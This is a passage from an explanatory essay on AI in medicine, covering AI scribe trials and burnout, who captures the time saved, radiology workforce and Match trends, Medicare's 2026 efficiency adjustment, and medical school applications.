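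The time savings at UCLA were small, at 23 seconds a note, or less than eight minutes over a day of 20 visits. But doctors in the Nabla group used the scribe in only 30 percent of visits. If it made no difference to the other visits, it saved about 78 seconds each time they used it. Clinicians in Wisconsin used theirs for about 70 percent of notes, which may be one reason they saved more.

Saving time doesn't seem to be the main benefit. Doctors with DAX Copilot saved no measurable time, yet their exhaustion fell at least as much as with Nabla. Afshar and Baumann interviewed ten of the Wisconsin clinicians, who described paying more attention to patients and feeling less mental strain. A doctor who no longer has to remember every detail for the note can listen to the patient, even if correcting the draft takes as long as writing the note. But the participants knew whether they had a scribe,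 so some of the improvement may come from hope or from gratitude to the employer. The Duke trial is weaker on this point because it had no group without a scribe.

Scribes did less for the positive side of the job. In Wisconsin, professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, which did not meet the trial's standard for a clear result. At Duke, scores for burnout from working with patients showed no meaningful difference. Both results fit with scribes removing unpleasant work and leaving the enjoyable part of the job unchanged. For a doctor deciding whether to stay, removing an unpleasant task helps as much as adding a task that is enjoyable to the same degree.

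Evidence from outside these trials is mixed. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians and found that burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent within 30 days, but it had no comparison group. In a study by Harvey et al. (2026), a scribe reduced the time clinicians spent on notes but did not significantly change burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* combined the available studies and found that a new study could plausibly show no effect on burnout. A hospital that buys a scribe can expect most of its doctors to like it, but it can't count on a large drop in burnout.

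Doctors in the UCLA trial also "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Like developers who use agents, doctors with a scribe do more checking and less writing. They probably lose less than developers do, because few people became doctors because they enjoy writing notes. Trainees may be an exception. Rotenstein and colleagues point out that residents learn from writing notes, and nobody yet knows what they miss when AI writes the first draft.

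### Who gets the saved time

Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe with 6,772 who didn't. For every eight hours of appointments, a scribe reduced note-writing by 16 minutes and total time on records by 13. Clinicians seem to have spent the other three minutes on different work in the records system, such as answering messages. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, and their work outside scheduled hours didn't clearly change. Most of the clinicians with a scribe had chosen to get one, so the comparison is less reliable than a trial, but it covers far more people.

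Suppose a doctor has 16 hours of appointments a week and each visit takes half an hour. With these averages, a scribe would save about 27 minutes a week, and extra visits would take up 15 of them. The doctor would keep only about 12 minutes, a little under half of the time saved.

How much this matters depends on what the doctor likes. Nadia values an hour with patients at +10, while Omar values it at −30 because he became a doctor for the pay. Both value an hour of writing notes at −40 and an hour of free time at 0. An hour of extra visits is 48 minutes with patients and 12 minutes of notes. The table shows what each doctor gains when a scribe saves an hour of note-writing, excluding any pay for extra visits.

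| Use of the saved hour | Nadia's gain | Omar's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Going home early | 40 | 40 |
| Longer visits | 50 | 10 |
| Extra visits | 40 | 8 |

If the clinic fills the freed hour with extra visits, Nadia gains as much as if she had gone home, while Omar loses most of his gain. Scribes should therefore help most with retaining doctors who like their patients, unless the extra visits make the day so rushed that even Nadia stops enjoying it.

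Hospitals have a financial reason to want extra visits. UCSF studied 1,565 of its doctors and found that those with AI scribes billed for 5.8 percent more work, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates. They also completed 0.8 more visits a week, according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Some of the extra revenue may come from more detailed notes, which let a hospital charge insurers and patients more for the same visit.

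A hospital can also recover the cost of the AI by paying for fewer human scribes, so doctors can keep the time the AI saves them instead of seeing more patients. In Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 as the AI spread, which saved $4.4 million.

### Whether doctors stay longer

None of these studies measured whether doctors with scribes stay in practice longer. The closest evidence comes from the Cleveland Clinic, which gave a scribe to more than 4,000 clinicians. MedCity News' *Ambient Scribes Improve Clinician Retention, Cleveland Clinic Research Shows* (2026) reports that 60 percent of users agreed the scribe made them more likely to remain in practice. Several told the clinic they would keep working full time or delay retirement because of it.

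The survey recorded only what people expected to do, so it doesn't establish the headline's claim that scribes improve retention. Doctors talk about leaving far more often than they leave. AMA's *40% of doctors eye exits. What can organizations do to keep them?* describes a survey from 2021 and 2022 in which 40 percent had at least a moderate interest in leaving their organisation within two years. At the 2019 rate, about 10 percent would leave practice in that time. Many of the others may have changed employer, which matters to a hospital but doesn't reduce the number of doctors. Someone who was never going to leave can also truthfully say that a scribe makes staying more likely.

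The trials were too small and short to show whether scribes reduce departures. At an annual departure rate of 4.9 percent, about two of the 238 doctors at UCLA would have left during the two months, with or without a scribe. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 4.5 percent, a trial would have to follow about 28,000 doctors in each group for a year. Large hospital groups could provide some evidence by comparing departures at clinics that introduced scribes at different times.

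Removing an AI scribe may affect doctors more than introducing one did. Nearly all the clinicians interviewed in Wisconsin said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost theirs. Some developers in METR's study similarly refused to work without AI. As scribes become standard, they will stop giving hospitals an advantage in recruiting, though a hospital without one may struggle to hire. Scribes could then affect where doctors work without changing how many stay in medicine.

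How an employer introduces the tool probably matters too. The Cleveland Clinic presented its scribe as a gift and didn't require anyone to see more patients in return. Its results may not carry over to a hospital that buys scribes to fit more visits into the day.

### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to read scans better than radiologists do within five years, or perhaps ten.

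The ten years have now passed, and the United States has more radiologists than it had in 2016. Fortune reported in May 2026 that they earned $571,000 on average in 2025. An American who started medical school in 2016 and chose radiology would have finished training in about 2025, so anyone who followed Hinton's advice probably gave up a great deal of money.

Hinton's forecast was about one task, reading scans. Radiologists also write reports and talk to patients, as McKay describes, and a doctor still has to sign the reports. Faster reading needn't put anyone out of work while enough patients are waiting.

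Past employment is a poor guide to the next ten years, though. For most of the past decade, each radiology AI program looked for only a few kinds of finding, so a radiologist still had to read the whole scan. A system that reads the whole scan and drafts the report would leave the radiologist much less to do. Someone who starts medical school in 2027 and chooses radiology will begin independent work in about 2036, and Hinton's mistake about 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen by then.

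Pay and employment figures don't show whether radiologists still like the work. Their burnout rate was 45.2 percent in 2025, slightly above the average for all doctors. AI may not be the cause, since family doctors, whose work is very different, had almost the same rate. An AI scribe that records conversations does little for a radiologist who spends the day reading scans.

### Why fewer students apply to radiology

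American medical students apply for residencies through the Match, a national system run by the NRMP. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that programmes in diagnostic and interventional radiology offered 1,478 positions, 5 percent more than a year earlier. But the number of applicants fell to 1,741, which is 14 percent below 2023. It had also fallen the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025). Across all of medicine, however, the Match had a record number of registrations (NRMP, 2026).

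Fear of AI is an obvious explanation. Students applied for the 2023 Match before ChatGPT came out, and the numbers have fallen since. In a 2021 survey, AI had put off about one in six American students who might otherwise have chosen radiology, and a loss of that size would be enough to explain a fall of 14 percent.

But that survey was done in 2021, before applicant numbers fell. If AI was already discouraging one potential applicant in six then, it can explain why numbers are lower now than in 2023 only if the fear has since grown. A 2026 survey of 401 Canadian medical students gives little sign of that. Only 2.5 percent, or about ten people, called AI extremely influential in their choice.

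Even so, 2.5 percent of all students could be a large number for a small specialty. RT Medical (2026) counts 48,050 active applicants in the 2026 Match, fewer than 4 percent of whom applied for radiology. The fall in radiology applicants since 2023 is about 280 people, or 0.6 percent of all applicants. A few students in every thousand changing their minds because of AI would explain most of that fall, and they would barely show up in a general survey. The Canadian figure also leaves out students who found AI somewhat influential.

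Tougher competition in earlier years is the main alternative explanation. About 2,020 people applied in 2023, so even with as many positions as in 2026, at most 73 percent could have got a place. In 2026 the maximum was 85 percent. Students who saw older classmates fail to get a place had good reason to choose another specialty, just as students in the cobweb model avoid engineering after a glut of engineers. Changes in immigration policy may also have discouraged some applicants from abroad by making hospitals more hesitant to sponsor visas.

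Competition explains the start of the fall better than its continuation, since the odds of getting a place have improved and applicants should eventually notice. They may take time to respond, because students often spend years building research and contacts in their chosen specialty. If numbers recover in the next two or three Matches, competition was probably the main cause. If they keep falling while nearly every applicant gets a place, fear of AI or of lower pay becomes a more likely explanation.

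Hospitals aren't short of trainee radiologists yet. AuntMinnie (2026) reports that programmes filled 148 of the 156 diagnostic positions and 66 of the 70 interventional positions that begin straight after medical school. As long as applicants outnumber places, a fall in applications changes who becomes a radiologist but not how many people do.

### How Medicare could take the gains

In the scan example, the insurer gained most by lowering the fee. Medicare took a step in this direction with its "efficiency adjustment" for 2026. According to Healthcare Dive (2025), regulators reasoned that technology makes many services easier to perform over time, so Medicare has been overpaying for them.

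Medicare gives each service points for the doctor's work, adds points for the practice's costs and for malpractice insurance, and multiplies the total by a dollar rate. The efficiency adjustment cuts the work points by 2.5 percent for services that Medicare doesn't pay for by time, such as scans and surgery. Office visits are exempt. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment* reports that the cut covers more than 7,000 services and that Medicare expects to make further cuts every three years.

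According to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, Medicare raised the dollar rate at the same time, by 3.26 percent for most doctors. Payment for the work part of a scan therefore rose by 0.7 percent in 2026 (1.0326 × 0.975 = 1.007), while payment for the work part of an office visit rose by the full 3.26 percent. But 2.5 percentage points of the rate increase applied only to 2026. Without them, payment for the work part of a scan would have fallen by 1.8 percent.

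These small cuts add up. Someone who starts training in 2026 and becomes a radiologist in 2035 would see cuts in 2026, 2029, 2032 and 2035. If each were 2.5 percent, Medicare's payment for the work of reading a scan, relative to an office visit, would be almost 10 percent lower than without the cuts.

Medicare bases the cut on a general measure of productivity and doesn't time each service, so a doctor loses the same 2.5 percent on each scan whether or not AI has made the work faster. The self-employed doctor in the earlier example reads 50 scans a day at $20 each. If the cut applies to the whole fee, the doctor's daily income without AI falls from $1,000 to $975. If AI lets the doctor read 60 scans, income rises to $1,170 before paying for the program. The doctor therefore keeps $170 of the $200 that the extra scans would have added without the cut.

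Some of the money Medicare takes from these services goes to other doctors, particularly those who mainly see patients in an office, because Medicare included 0.49 points in the dollar rate's rise to keep total spending about level. AI scribes speed up office visits, which are exempt from the cut. Family doctors and their employers therefore keep the gains from scribes for now, while radiologists and surgeons are paid less because of gains they may not have made yet.

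Lower fees are unlikely to drive many radiologists out soon, because most would find it hard to earn $571,000 a year elsewhere. Medical students can still choose a specialty that relies on office visits, so if AI cuts the value of reading scans, the first sign will probably be fewer applicants to radiology in the residency Match.

### Who applies to medical school

Interest in medicine has grown recently. HealthLeaders' *U.S. med schools enroll 100K students in 2025, record number* (2025) reports 54,699 applicants to American medical schools for 2025, up 5.3 percent after three years of decline. First-time applicants rose by 8.4 percent, while repeat applicants fell by 3.6 percent. The schools admitted 23,440 new students, the largest class so far.

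One good year proves little, because applicant numbers can swing sharply. AAMC's *2025 Fall Applicant, Matriculant, and Enrollment Data Tables* (2025) show that first-time applicants rose by 21 percent during the pandemic, to 46,756, and fell by 17 percent the next year. The 2025 figure of 41,830 is the highest in the past decade apart from that jump. Most of the 2025 applicants applied in 2024, before AI agents had changed much for programmers and before the mathematical results of 2026. More recently, health enrolment grew in autumn 2026 while computer science shrank, but most of those health students will not become doctors.

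A programmer who moves into medicine for its security usually has to take science courses and pass an entrance exam, then complete four years of medical school and at least three of residency. Someone who starts at 30 may be 40 before practising independently. Choosing medicine for security makes most sense for students who haven't yet started a career, but they are hard to identify in the data because nobody records which of them would otherwise have studied computer science.

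Residency places limit how many doctors can qualify, so a rush into medicine would change who gets in but wouldn't produce a glut of doctors. Suppose 55,000 people apply for 23,500 medical school places, and another 10,000 join them because they no longer trust software or mathematics as careers. If everyone has the same chance, the newcomers take about 3,600 places, or 15 percent of the class, from people who would otherwise have become doctors.

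The newcomers won't necessarily be less devoted than the people they replace. The Zambian health workers recruited with career posters were about as committed as the others, but they had applied for modest jobs in remote areas. A medical career offers high pay as well as security, so it could attract more people like Omar. Medical schools try to filter them out by interviewing applicants and looking for volunteer work, but an applicant who wants a safe career can volunteer too.

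What the newcomers enjoy may matter more than how devoted they are. Someone who would have enjoyed programming or proving theorems is likely to enjoy working out a difficult diagnosis, which AI may do increasingly well. Examining patients, winning their trust and explaining bad news are safer from automation. A student who chooses medicine in 2026 because it looks secure, and hopes to spend the day solving puzzles, could qualify in the mid-2030s to find that the job is still secure but AI now works out the difficult diagnoses.
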